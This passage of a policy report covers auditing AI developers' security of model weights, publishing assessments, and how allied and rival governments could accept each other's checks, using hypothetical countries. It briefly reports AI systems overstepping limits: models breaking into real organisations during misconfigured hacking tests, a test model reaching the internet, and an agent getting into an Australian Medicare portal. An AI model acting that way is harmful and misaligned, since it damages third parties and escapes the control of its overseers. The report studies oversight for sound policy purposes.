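3. External auditor: an independent "auditor or evaluator" assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. Board committee: an independent committee of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal and external auditors.

In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the commitments as self-regulation. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no common auditor and the Accord specifies no single testing method. The companies agreed to meet and develop standards themselves.

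Officials and the companies set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled its standards.

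OpenAI says its agreements with the four evaluators support its commitments under the Accord. Anthropic works with METR and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, but it is unclear whether either will be its auditor under the Accord. The other signatories have until the end of December to hire an auditor.

The loudest complaints about the Accord have come from people who run audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out its worst risks. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also calls for rules, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting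 careful ones.

Both firms could profit from the rules they want. Schellman already sells accredited AI audits, and requiring accreditation could bring it business while excluding small research groups that know more about the models. Desai accepts that an audit needs technical evaluators as well as people trained in assurance. The objection is still good because the Accord's text leaves those questions open, and Brundage and colleagues had asked for similar rules eight months before the Accord was signed.

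The Accord also has no provision for protecting model weights from theft, a gap that matters more to a foreign government. Its four layers cover what models can do and whether they behave. If Larkfield had signed it, an auditor could complete every assessment it calls for without asking why 300 engineers can copy the weights. Belmark could reasonably take a good report as some evidence that Larkfield watches its models closely, but it would need a separate audit to learn whether Larkfield could prevent the weights from being stolen.

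### The risk that assessors add

Each outside assessor is one more organisation that can leak a secret or make a dangerous mistake. Ofonagoro linked the 2026 testing incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a single contractor. The contractor was Irregular, a company that assesses how well models can attack computer systems. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

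Tests of this kind can go wrong if the model finds a route to the internet, as happened in OpenAI's own test in July. An assessor that works for several developers can also repeat the same error at each of them.

The companies shared a contractor, but that doesn't show the contractor was at fault, since a developer may have set up part of the test itself. Foreign governments should read the companies' accounts with some care. A developer has a reason to emphasise a wrong setting, because it sounds easier to fix than a model willing to attack strangers, and Irregular has its own reputation to protect.

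Developers can reduce the risk by having assessors work on site, giving them monitored computers, and dividing the work so that no single person sees everything. Brundage and colleagues also describe secure computing environments that let an assessor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

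Some of these precautions make the audit less independent. If Larkfield owns the auditors' computers, it may be able to see what they are looking for and prepare for their next question. Auditors who bring their own equipment avoid that problem but have to protect whatever they take away. Belmark could ask who controlled the equipment and whether anyone had checked the auditors' security before Larkfield let them in.

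## How much of a security assessment can be made public

Belmark can ask good questions about an audit of Larkfield only if it knows that the audit took place and roughly what it covered. Astria wants Belmark to believe the result, but a thief can also read anything Astria publishes. Some parts of an assessment would help a thief far more than others, so Astria can publish the safer parts and withhold the rest.

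### Six parts of an assessment

| Part | What readers gain | What a thief gains | A reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, such as RAND's SL3 | They learn which attackers the defences should stop | Almost nothing | Publish |
| Threshold for passing, or for starting a review | They can tell a demanding check from an easy one | A little, and a company might stay just below the line | Publish, at least in general terms |
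| Method | They can judge how hard the examiners looked | Little from a description, but a lot from the exact tests | Publish the description only |
| Assessor | They can look for missing skills and conflicts of interest | People to hack, bribe or recruit, if the report names them | Name the firm but not its staff |
| Result | They learn whether the company passed | The name of a weak target, if it failed | Publish after allowing time for repairs |
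| Unrepaired weaknesses | They learn what could still go wrong | A way in | Publish only their number and age |

The method is easy to split into a part that can be published and a part that should stay secret. Astria can announce that an outside team spent four weeks trying to copy Larkfield's weights, starting with an ordinary employee's login. Thieves would learn little from this, since they already know that employees have logins. They would learn much more from an account of which login got the team furthest. The exact tests of a model should also be kept from its developer, which could train the model to do well on them.

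Results are harder to publish, because leaving a developer out can reveal that it failed. If Astria examines three developers and names only the two that passed, everyone can identify the third. Astria could instead give all three the same 90 days to fix problems, then publish every result on the same day.

A company can usually describe a weakness safely after fixing it, as OpenAI did with the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Other developers can then check for the same mistake. Before the fix, secrecy mostly protects against less capable thieves, since a leading intelligence service may find the weakness itself.

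### The unpublished American framework

The US government has kept even the less sensitive parts of its testing framework secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the June executive order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework, which sets out how companies and agencies work together. When the White House announced in August that the framework was complete, an official said the administration did not have to "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. The White House also argued that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

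That is a good reason to hide the tests, but a weaker reason to hide the rules around them. Some of the rules leaked within a day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a model is covered if it has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define either. During a review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. A thief would expect these precautions anyway. But a developer would want to know how officials define "state-of-the-art", and allies would want to know whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner, which was also unclear.

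Companies that the White House did not invite to its briefing could not read the framework either. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of partners. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry, objected that the public can't judge whether the tests are any good or see who helped shape the process.

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that sharing the framework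 only with the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to read it while drafting its own AI laws.

Export controls offer a possible compromise. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the US government has for decades published technical thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while classifying its methods of assessment. A company could look up the threshold and work out its obligations. De Mooy wants a similar public list of the AI capabilities that trigger a review.

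The comparison with encryption is useful but imperfect, because anyone can look up the key length of an encryption product, but a developer has to test a model to learn how well it can hack. If the tests are secret, publishing the pass mark would not help the developer much. Officials could instead publish a limit on the computing used in training, since a company knows in advance how much it will use. A bill in Congress sets the limit at 10²⁶ operations and the EU sets it at 10²⁵. But a company could train just below the limit, or add dangerous abilities later with little extra computing. De Mooy therefore treats the limit as a way for developers to know when to expect a review, whose outcome depends on the secret tests.

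De Mooy also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, plus prompt notice of any restriction. These would reveal very little about how to attack a model. But days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

In *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists calls for published criteria for AI partners, citing a group that CISA set up in 2021 for government and industry to work together on cyber defence. CISA never published clear rules for joining. Most of the first members were large cloud and security firms, and CISA's own advisers later told it to explain its requirements. The federation would let the public comment on the criteria for AI partners before they became final, but would keep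 test results secret. Its proposed assessors would send the NSA a classified report stating, for each standard, whether the model was above the threshold, below it or undetermined.

### What the government released

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. The group's reasons include the administration's past retaliation against an AI company (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything of interest blacked out.

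The group then agreed to narrow its request, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". For some records it also cited companies' confidential information or the privacy of presidential advice.

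The government had to supply an index of what it was withholding. The index shows that the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said the partners came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. This suggests that developers proposed their own customers and officials approved them, which fits the reports about GPT-5.6.

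The refusal also seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August. One of the legal grounds for withholding the framework applies only to classified information, yet the official had defended keeping unclassified material private. The official may have been speaking generally, or the framework may contain some classified passages. But the government claimed that it could not release any part of the framework, even with the secrets removed.

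Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November. There is no known public reply to the coalition's letter, and no later release of the framework.

### Britain's public reports on Huawei

Britain was much more open about its examination of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the British government. It was set up to examine Huawei products used in British networks.

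The centre belonged to Huawei, so its independence needed protection. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes the safeguards. The 38 staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, and one recruit who failed the vetting had to leave. Both the government and Huawei checked the building, which was secure enough to hold all of Huawei's source code. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters each year. In 2018 the staff completed 39 examinations of individual products and three examinations of how telecoms operators had combined them.

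The Oversight Board, set up in 2014, supervised the centre. In 2019 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from government and the telecoms industry. Every year the board sent a report to the prime minister's National Security Adviser and published it.

The 2019 report had no secret annex, and every board member, including Huawei's, agreed to it. It covered staffing, the number of examinations, the independence audit and the defects in Huawei's engineering. The board said it needed to publish technical detail to justify its grade and to warn operators that had no seat on the board.

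| Report | How sure the board was that the risks were under control | Huawei's progress on repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, 2016 and 2017 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | Not yet the main issue |
| 2018 | Only "limited assurance" | The board reported new engineering problems |
| 2019 | Limited assurance | "No material progress" |
| 2020 | Limited assurance | "Limited progress" |

The HCSEC Oversight Board gave favourable grades from its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report* through its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). The board thought the centre's work was good, and that work made it doubt Huawei. "Limited assurance" therefore does not describe a shallow examination here, although it does in an AAL-1 audit.

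Publication does not seem to have changed Huawei's conduct much. Huawei proposed a programme of improvements, but the HCSEC Oversight Board judged its plans inadequate in 2019 and again in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). Two years after the downgrade, the board reported only limited progress. Publication may have contributed little even to that, since Huawei's executive on the board already knew the findings and British officials could press the company in private.

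It is also hard to show that the reports changed government decisions. Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, but the board said it had no input into that year's policy changes. American sanctions on Huawei are a likelier cause of the decision than the board's grade, which had not changed.

Foreign governments could read the board's reports, which contained good evidence about security. But many of these governments were worried about trust, a question the reports could not settle and on which the board had much less evidence. Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post that the 2019 report ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects. A government could accept this and still fear that China would exploit the defects or order Huawei to add new ones.

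Readers also interpreted the same grade differently. In 2019 Li and Soo described Huawei as a major risk to British networks. A year later, with the grade unchanged, Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no 'significant improvement' in Huawei's overall security practices* reported that all the perceived risks were manageable. If Astria publishes a grade, it should explain in plain words what the grade means.

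### Three versions of one report

The British board published its full analysis, but an examiner of Larkfield would probably find details too dangerous to publish. Under graded disclosure, the examiner writes a full report for the regulator, a summary for allies and a short statement for the public.

| Finding | Astria's regulator reads | Belmark reads | The public reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 engineers can copy the weights, against SL3's limit of 20 | Their names, roles and accounts | The number, and Larkfield's plan to reduce it | Larkfield fails a requirement on staff access |
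| Two serious weaknesses remain | How each works and how to repair it | Which kinds of system they affect | Two remain, and the older is 40 days old |
| A supplier refused to let the examiners in | The supplier's name, its address and its reason | What the supplier does for Larkfield | The examination left out one supplier's site |

In a SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses a company's security controls. The company normally shows the report only to customers and others with a reason to read it, but can publish a shorter version called SOC 3.

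Under graded disclosure, Belmark has to trust whoever shortened the report. A minister could cut an embarrassing finding and call it a security risk. The examiners could make this harder by writing all three versions themselves and signing a declaration that the shorter ones leave out details but do not change the conclusions. Astria could also let a Belmark official read the full report in a secure room without taking a copy. Cryptographic methods might one day let Larkfield prove some facts without showing the evidence, but they matter more between rivals.

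Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of checks in the White House Accord. None includes a version of the auditor's report for allies or the public, though a company could choose to publish one.

### A specimen public statement

Suppose an invented audit firm, Northgate, examines Larkfield. Its public statement might read:

> **Security of model weights at Larkfield, 1 October**
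>
> Northgate examined Larkfield against RAND's SL3 between 1 March and 31 August. Astria's government chose Northgate and paid it from a levy on AI developers. Northgate does no other work for Larkfield. We examined every system that we know holds model weights, including test systems and backups, except at one supplier's site, where the supplier refused us entry. We took lists of accounts directly from Larkfield's systems. An outside team, starting with an employee's login, tried for four weeks to copy the weights and failed. Larkfield does not meet SL3, mainly because it falls short of a requirement on staff access, which it has agreed to meet by 31 January. We found nine serious weaknesses and have confirmed that Larkfield repaired seven. It has known about the older of the remaining two for 40 days. This statement expires on 31 March, or sooner if Larkfield moves weights to a new site.

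Belmark could reasonably infer that an ordinary criminal would struggle to steal the weights and that a dishonest employee is a greater danger. It would also learn that Astria is willing to publish bad news about Larkfield. If no new statement appeared by April, Belmark would know to stop relying on this one.

Belmark could not infer that the weights were safe from an intelligence service. SL3 is not meant to stop one, and such a service could keep trying for longer than four weeks. The supplier might also hold a copy that Northgate never saw. Belmark would learn nothing about Larkfield's training methods, its owners, the danger of its models, or whether Astria's own agencies could take the weights.

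A thief would learn from the statement that staff access is a weak point and that one supplier has not been inspected. This would help somewhat, but a capable thief would probably try employees and suppliers anyway, and the statement does not identify the staff or the supplier.

Astria could instead have published only the sentence "Larkfield has completed a rigorous independent security review." That would not help a thief, but Belmark would not know what Northgate had examined, which standard it had used, or even whether Larkfield had passed.

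### When openness lowers trust

The coalition that wrote to Trump argued that secrecy would erode public trust. Secrecy has produced suspicion, and Protect Democracy's lead lawyer told Marcus that it was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". But this suspicion doesn't prove that publication would make people trust the government or the companies more.

Publication lowered trust in Huawei. The Register's *UK's Huawei handler dials back support for Chinese giant's kit* (2018) said the downgrade had "profound implications" for Huawei equipment unless the company could restore confidence. A developer that expects similar headlines may show examiners less next time, or refuse to take part if the process is voluntary. This may be the best argument for American secrecy, since the government needs companies to hand over their models willingly.

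But secrecy can deter companies too. The Federation of American Scientists points out that developers can't check whether the government applies its secret tests consistently to every firm. Astria could reduce both problems by publishing its rules from the start and publishing results only after companies have had time to fix any flaws.

A fall in trust is also the right response to a bad result. If Larkfield's defences are poor, Belmark is better off knowing before it shares a secret. Astria needs Belmark to trust the examiners, and publishing some failures can help with that. But publishing failures can also cast doubt on earlier assessments, as the Huawei reports show. The defects behind the 2018 downgrade were deep, so some had probably existed while the board was still giving favourable grades. A careful reader might trust the board more for correcting itself, but would have to reconsider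 its first three reports.

Unlike Britain, which was criticising a foreign company, Astria would be criticising its own. A bad grade could cost Larkfield export sales and embarrass the government that had supported it. Astria would have little reason to invent a failure, so Belmark could take a published one very seriously. Belmark should be more cautious about an unbroken run of good grades, especially if Astria does not explain how the examiners reached them.

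## How allied governments share and accept each other's assessments

When allies share a secret, one careless ally puts all of them at risk. Suppose five sites hold copies of Larkfield's model weights: two of its own data centres, a cloud provider's site in a third country, Astria's government laboratory and Belmark's testing institute. A thief needs to steal from only one site, because every copy works equally well. If each site has an illustrative 2 per cent risk of theft in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. Over five years it is about 40 per cent.

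Suppose Belmark's institute is careless and its risk is 10 per cent. The total yearly risk rises to about 17 per cent. Halving the risk at the other four sites would bring it down to about 13.5 per cent, while raising Belmark to the others' standard would bring it back to 9.6 per cent. Real risks aren't independent, since several sites may use the same contractor or software, and a thief who has a choice will look for the worst-defended site. Either way, the basic problem is that Astria depends on checks that other governments carry out in places it can't inspect.

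Allies have long had this problem with military secrets and security products. They usually handle it through mutual recognition, in which one government accepts another's certificate without repeating the examination.

### Vouching for each other's cleared companies

Most allied governments accept each other's facility clearances under security agreements. If an American contractor wants to give secret work to a company abroad, the process goes roughly like this:

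1. Agreement: the two governments promise to give each other's secrets substantially the same protection. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *International security requirements*, this does not commit either of them to share anything. Washington doesn't list all its partners, because some asked it to keep their agreements confidential.
2. Clearance: the foreign company's own government vets it. Britain's agreement with Brazil, in the UK government's *Agreement Exchange Mutual Protection Classified Information* (2026), says that each side decides under its national laws and rules. The UK government's *UK Hungary Agreement Protection Classified Information* (2026) also leaves the decision to the state with jurisdiction over the company.
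3. Confirmation: the American contractor asks DCSA, which handles most American clearances, to verify the foreign one. Its request gives the level needed, the company's name and address, a security contact and the reason. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* says that all verification must go through government channels, so a letter from the company itself won't do.
4. Contract: the foreign company agrees not to pass the information to anyone else without permission or use it for another purpose. If it loses any, it must promptly tell its own government.
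5. Renewal: the American contractor has to verify the clearance again every year.

The American side asks whether the company holds a certain level of clearance but does not ask for the inspectors' findings. The two governments may also have reached their decisions in quite different ways. Britain and the United States, for example, accept each other's clearances despite having different citizenship rules.

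A partner government's acceptance of a company's clearance ends when the company's own government withdraws the clearance. Agreements of this kind usually require the withdrawing government to tell its partner. If it forgets, the yearly check should reveal the withdrawal, though possibly many months late. The partner can also stop sending secrets at any time, since it never promised to send them.

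The system works in the other direction too. If Belmark gave Larkfield a classified contract under similar rules, Astria's inspectors would enforce Belmark's security requirements. Larkfield would need Belmark's written consent before showing the material to a citizen of a third country, which could be awkward for a developer that recruits worldwide. It would presumably also need consent to train a commercial model on the material, since that is different from the contracted use.

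A security agreement gives Belmark fairly good protection for a secret document that it sends to Larkfield. It gives little assurance about Larkfield's own secrets, because the clearance may not cover the engineers who can copy the weights.

### Product certificates and their ceiling

Governments also accept each other's certificates for security products such as firewalls, smart cards and disk encryption. Common Criteria is an international standard for examining these products, and the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement is the agreement to accept the results. The arrangement had 36 participants by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Some participants issue certificates (18 did in March 2023), and the rest only accept them.

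A manufacturer states what its product protects and which threats it protects against, then pays a licensed laboratory to examine it. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Other participants can read the certificate, the manufacturer's security claims and a summary report, but the laboratory's detailed findings normally stay with the certification body. To keep standards similar, experts from other participating countries periodically assess each certification body, partly by following its work on a real product.

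The arrangement limits the assurance level that participants must recognise. Common Criteria has seven levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, with deeper examination at each higher level. Participants recognise most certificates only up to EAL2, even if the product passed at a higher level. They recognise certificates up to EAL4 for some products that meet a "collaborative Protection Profile", a set of requirements that governments, laboratories and manufacturers write together for one type of product.

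Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* records how the participants planned the lower ceiling in September 2012. They all agreed that shared profiles would help produce "repeatable, comparable, effective" results, but two countries objected to limiting recognition to EAL2 where no shared profile applied. There is a good case for the limit, because a deep examination depends heavily on the examiners' skill, so a high grade from one country may not mean the same as one from another. Some European governments, which worked together more closely, accepted each other's certificates at higher levels for products such as smart cards.

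A participating country can refuse another country's certificate if it wants to use the product to protect classified information. Certificates move to an archive after five years unless someone extends them. A country can also stop issuing certificates, as Britain did in 2019. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that examining individual products was becoming less relevant, because good security also depends on how an organisation designs its systems and how quickly it responds to threats. Britain still accepts other countries' certificates, which saves it the work of evaluating products but depends on other countries being willing to issue them.

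The British objection is stronger for an AI developer. Larkfield could protect its weights with certified encryption hardware and still give 300 engineers access to them. A certificate also covers one version of a product, and Larkfield may change its systems every week.

The ceiling on which levels governments accept from each other is the more useful model. Belmark could agree to accept Astria's finding that Larkfield meets SL3 but insist on sending its own experts if Astria claimed SL4. Even RAND's experts disagreed about SL4, so two honest governments could reach different conclusions about the same building.

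### AUKUS authorised users

Since September 2024, approved companies in the AUKUS defence partnership's three member countries, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, have been able to exchange much of their military technology without an American licence for each transfer. The US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) contains the final rule.

1. Enrolment: a British or Australian company signs terms and conditions, including the rules on passing technology to others. Its own government then reviews it, together with the State Department. American companies have no equivalent review and need only be registered with the State Department and eligible for export licences.
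2. Listing: an approved company goes on a list of authorised users. More than 700 had joined by the end of 2025.
3. Transfer: the sender checks that the recipient is on the list and that the technology isn't on a separate list of exclusions. If both checks succeed, it can go ahead.
4. Onward movement: sending the technology to a fourth country normally needs American permission. This also applies to equipment that a British company makes from American designs it received under the exemption.

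Over three months, the State Department found that about 18 per cent of licence requests for Australia and Britain involved technology that the AUKUS exemption didn't cover. It handled those requests in 16.6 days on average, so the licences still required didn't cause long delays. The United States, Australia and Britain each keep their own list of exclusions, and the lists differ slightly. Britain's 22-page licence for authorised users, for example, has its own list of permitted items, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense Trade* (2024).

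Acceptance ends when a company is removed from the list. One commenter on the draft wanted the three governments to announce removals publicly. The State Department replied that users are responsible for checking the list. An exporter that checked in March and shipped in June could therefore send controlled technology to a company that had lost its approval in between.

The rule gives little indication of how thorough the vetting is. When one commenter asked whether it included audits, certifications or reviews of suppliers, the State Department answered only that it was an "intergovernmental process". Another commenter said the three countries needed to harmonise their cybersecurity standards, and the department called this outside the scope of the rule. The governments therefore accept each other's companies without a published common standard for the computers that will store the technology,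 though they may have agreed on more in private.

An AI developer could join a similar scheme, but the existing AUKUS scheme would not have removed the need for the licence that the Commerce Department demanded of Anthropic in June 2026. The AUKUS exemption covers only the State Department's licence requirements, so an approved company in Sydney would still have needed a Commerce licence.

### What allies share about AI

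The closest relationship in AI testing is between the British and American institutes. In April 2024 they signed a memorandum planning to exchange staff, share information about the capabilities and risks of models, and test at least one model together. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues praised the agreement and the joint pre-release tests that followed in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), and thought Britain might already be ahead of the United States in sensitive security evaluations. Both institutes have since been renamed and the American one's role has changed, so this evidence covers only the start of their cooperation.

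A more recent opinion article published by CEPA, a think tank in Washington, quotes Herbie Bradley as calling the partnership with the United States "very robust" because of Britain's place in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Bradley is well informed about the British institute but hardly neutral, because he helped set it up.

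The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its first joint test used Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published, and covered general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. In a later exercise, the network tested agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or could carry out cyber attacks. The testers found that small differences in how they ran a model could change the results. This is a good reason to test together, since governments that test separately may disagree about a model only because they used different settings.

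Because the model was already published, the ten governments also avoided the hardest part of cooperation, which is persuading a company to show its secrets to all of them. As a result, they learned nothing about how a company protects those secrets.

In April 2024, agencies from all five Five Eyes countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which advises organisations to keep model weights in a tightly restricted part of their systems and to consider using special hardware to protect them. The advice is for organisations that run AI systems, especially systems developed by someone else. The agencies did not report whether any developer follows it.

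CEPA says the UK AI Security Institute was the only non-American body that received Claude Mythos, a restricted model, to judge its safety. Within a week, the institute published an evaluation warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. Other governments could read the warning but had to rely on Britain's work because they couldn't repeat it.

Even Britain's access may be fragile, because it depends on agreements with developers, most of which are American, and on the US government's willingness to allow it. The Commerce Department's licence demand in June covered any foreign person, which on its face would include a British government tester.

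### Why so little of this concerns the companies

No known AI arrangement routinely gives an ally findings about a developer's own security. The institutes share results about what models can do and how well their safeguards work. For example, their work on OpenAI's models and products has produced no published finding on whether a spy could copy the company's model weights.

Under the older arrangements, governments do share information about companies, but only a clearance level, a product certificate or a name on a list. So Belmark could receive a detailed report on Larkfield's model and a one-line answer about Larkfield's classified work, and still learn nothing about the 300 engineers.

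Intelligence agencies may share much more in private. If the NSA knew that foreign spies had got into an American developer, it might well warn its British counterpart. But no ally is entitled to such a warning, and a country outside the closest alliances is less likely to get one.

Part of the gap may arise because the people who test models mostly work in technology or commerce departments, while counterintelligence officers handle company security. Zelikow and colleagues wanted a single institution, or a small group of them, that could work inside and outside frontier companies while protecting their intellectual property. It would serve a coalition of close allies, with wider circles for other countries. Such a body could combine the two kinds of knowledge, but it would also become a very attractive target.

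### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows that mutual recognition can work well but can also fail quickly. Regulators around the world had long relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify American aircraft. The European Union and the United States had a formal agreement to accept much of each other's work. This saved manufacturers from proving the same thing many times.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, after letting Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

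After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European Union did so the next day, while the FAA still said it saw no basis for grounding. The FAA reversed its position on 13 March, after most other major regulators had acted.

The FAA allowed the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. Other regulators might once have followed, but the European regulator did its own review and test flights, added conditions and approved the aircraft ten weeks later. China did not approve the design changes until December 2021. European officials also said they would look more closely at later Boeing aircraft.

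The European agreement survived, and other regulators still relied on the FAA for much routine work, but they stopped automatically accepting its certification on the questions where its judgement had failed. They could do this because they still had their own engineers and test pilots. A country that had closed its technical offices to save money would have had to choose between trusting the FAA and grounding the aircraft indefinitely.

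In *Assuring Intelligence*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen uses aviation as an encouraging example for AI. Independent crash investigations and protected reporting of near misses helped spread American safety standards abroad, and Nguyen thinks the first country to build trusted ways of checking AI could gain a similar advantage. The 737 MAX case supports part of this argument, since investigators published what had gone wrong and other regulators could act on it. It also shows the danger of a regulator leaving too much of the checking to the company.

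The theft of an AI model, unlike a plane crash, can go unnoticed. Belmark might continue to accept Astria's certificates for years after a model's weights were stolen. It therefore needs to check how Astria does its vetting before any failure comes to light.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, AUKUS and the network of AI institutes, which gives it about as many ties to Washington as any country has.

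Its ties were meant for other things. An agent that enters a government website is not exporting military technology or testing a model with a partner. It need not involve a cleared contractor's secrets either. The same gap would exist between Astria and Belmark if they had all the arrangements that today's allies have:

| What happens at Larkfield | What those arrangements would do for Belmark |
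|---|---|
| It loses a secret document from Belmark | Larkfield must tell Astria promptly, and Astria would normally tell Belmark |
| Astria withdraws its facility clearance | Belmark should get a notice, or find out at the next yearly check |
| Its new model turns out to be good at hacking | The testing institutes might share the result if Larkfield and Astria agree |
| A spy copies its weights | Nothing guarantees a warning |
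| Its agent enters a Belmark government website | Nothing guarantees a warning |

Belmark could ask for an agreement that fills the last two rows by requiring Larkfield to notify both governments within, say, 72 hours of finding that its weights had leaked or that one of its models had entered a system without permission. Belmark wouldn't need to see any of Larkfield's secrets, and this would be simpler than agreeing on a common security standard.

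A reporting deadline would help only after someone at Larkfield noticed an incident. OpenAI took a week to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in. If it was equally slow to notice the Medicare access, a duty to report would have shortened the delay by less than three months. If it knew early, the duty could have removed most of the delay. Belmark should therefore ask how Larkfield monitors its agents, as well as how quickly it promises to report incidents.

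The agent's access to a portal doesn't prove that it read anyone's medical records. But Australia's officials needed to know about the access early to find out whether it had, because computer logs may not last for months.

### The case against deeper sharing

The simplest objection is that reports can leak. If Astria sends its full findings on Larkfield to five allies, and each has a 2 per cent chance of losing them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is again about 9.6 per cent. Astria could leave out any weakness that Larkfield hasn't yet repaired, but then its allies wouldn't know about the weaknesses that matter most.

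Larkfield also worries that sharing could help its competitors. Belmark may have an AI company of its own that would like to know how Larkfield arranges its data centres or what it plans to release, and officials also leave government for industry. The security agreements restrict what each government may do with the other's information, including proprietary information, but officials who change jobs can still remember what they read. If Larkfield expected Astria to share the report with allies, it might show Astria less. That would weaken Astria's own vetting and harm any ally that relied on it.

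The greater danger for a smaller ally may be dependence on American assessments. The most advanced AI developers are mostly American, and an ally that accepts the US government's findings has little reason to pay for its own expertise. After a few years, it may no longer be able to tell a careful assessment from a political one. CEPA's article says governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives them a reason not to. Some Americans see this dependence as an advantage. Nguyen writes that the country with the first trusted frameworks will influence the infrastructure its allies rely on.

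Under AUKUS, Australian and British companies get quicker access to American technology, but American rules still apply when they want to sell what they make from it elsewhere. An ally that received a restricted AI model on similar terms might need the US government's permission before sharing anything it had built with the model.

These arguments are strong against sharing everything with everyone, but weaker against sharing a few facts with a few governments. Separate checks also have drawbacks. If five governments each insisted on inspecting Larkfield, five more groups of people would know its weaknesses. CEPA's article also warns that companies could face a confusing patchwork of overlapping evaluations.

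A narrower arrangement could borrow from all three older ones. Astria would confirm once a year that Larkfield meets SL3, as governments do with facility clearances, and say which sites it had examined. As under Common Criteria, experts from Belmark would occasionally watch Astria's inspectors at work, and could judge their competence without taking the findings back to Belmark. If Larkfield lost its approval, Astria would tell Belmark that day rather than leave it to notice that Larkfield was missing from a list of approved companies. Belmark would keep a small inspection team, mainly so that Astria knew Belmark could inspect Larkfield itself.

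## Checking companies under an agreement between rival governments

Watching Astria's inspectors would do little to reassure a rival, because a rival doubts the government that employs them. Suppose Belmark is now Astria's rival, and the two agree that no company in either country will train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. Larkfield might break the rule on its own, or Astria might order it to. If Astria gave the order, everyone in the country who could expose the breach would be under pressure to stay silent.

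### Why a domestic audit is not enough

Astria can withdraw the licence of any audit firm based there, prosecute the firm's staff for revealing secrets or read its files. Even an honest firm might examine only the data centres that Larkfield and the government had prepared for it.

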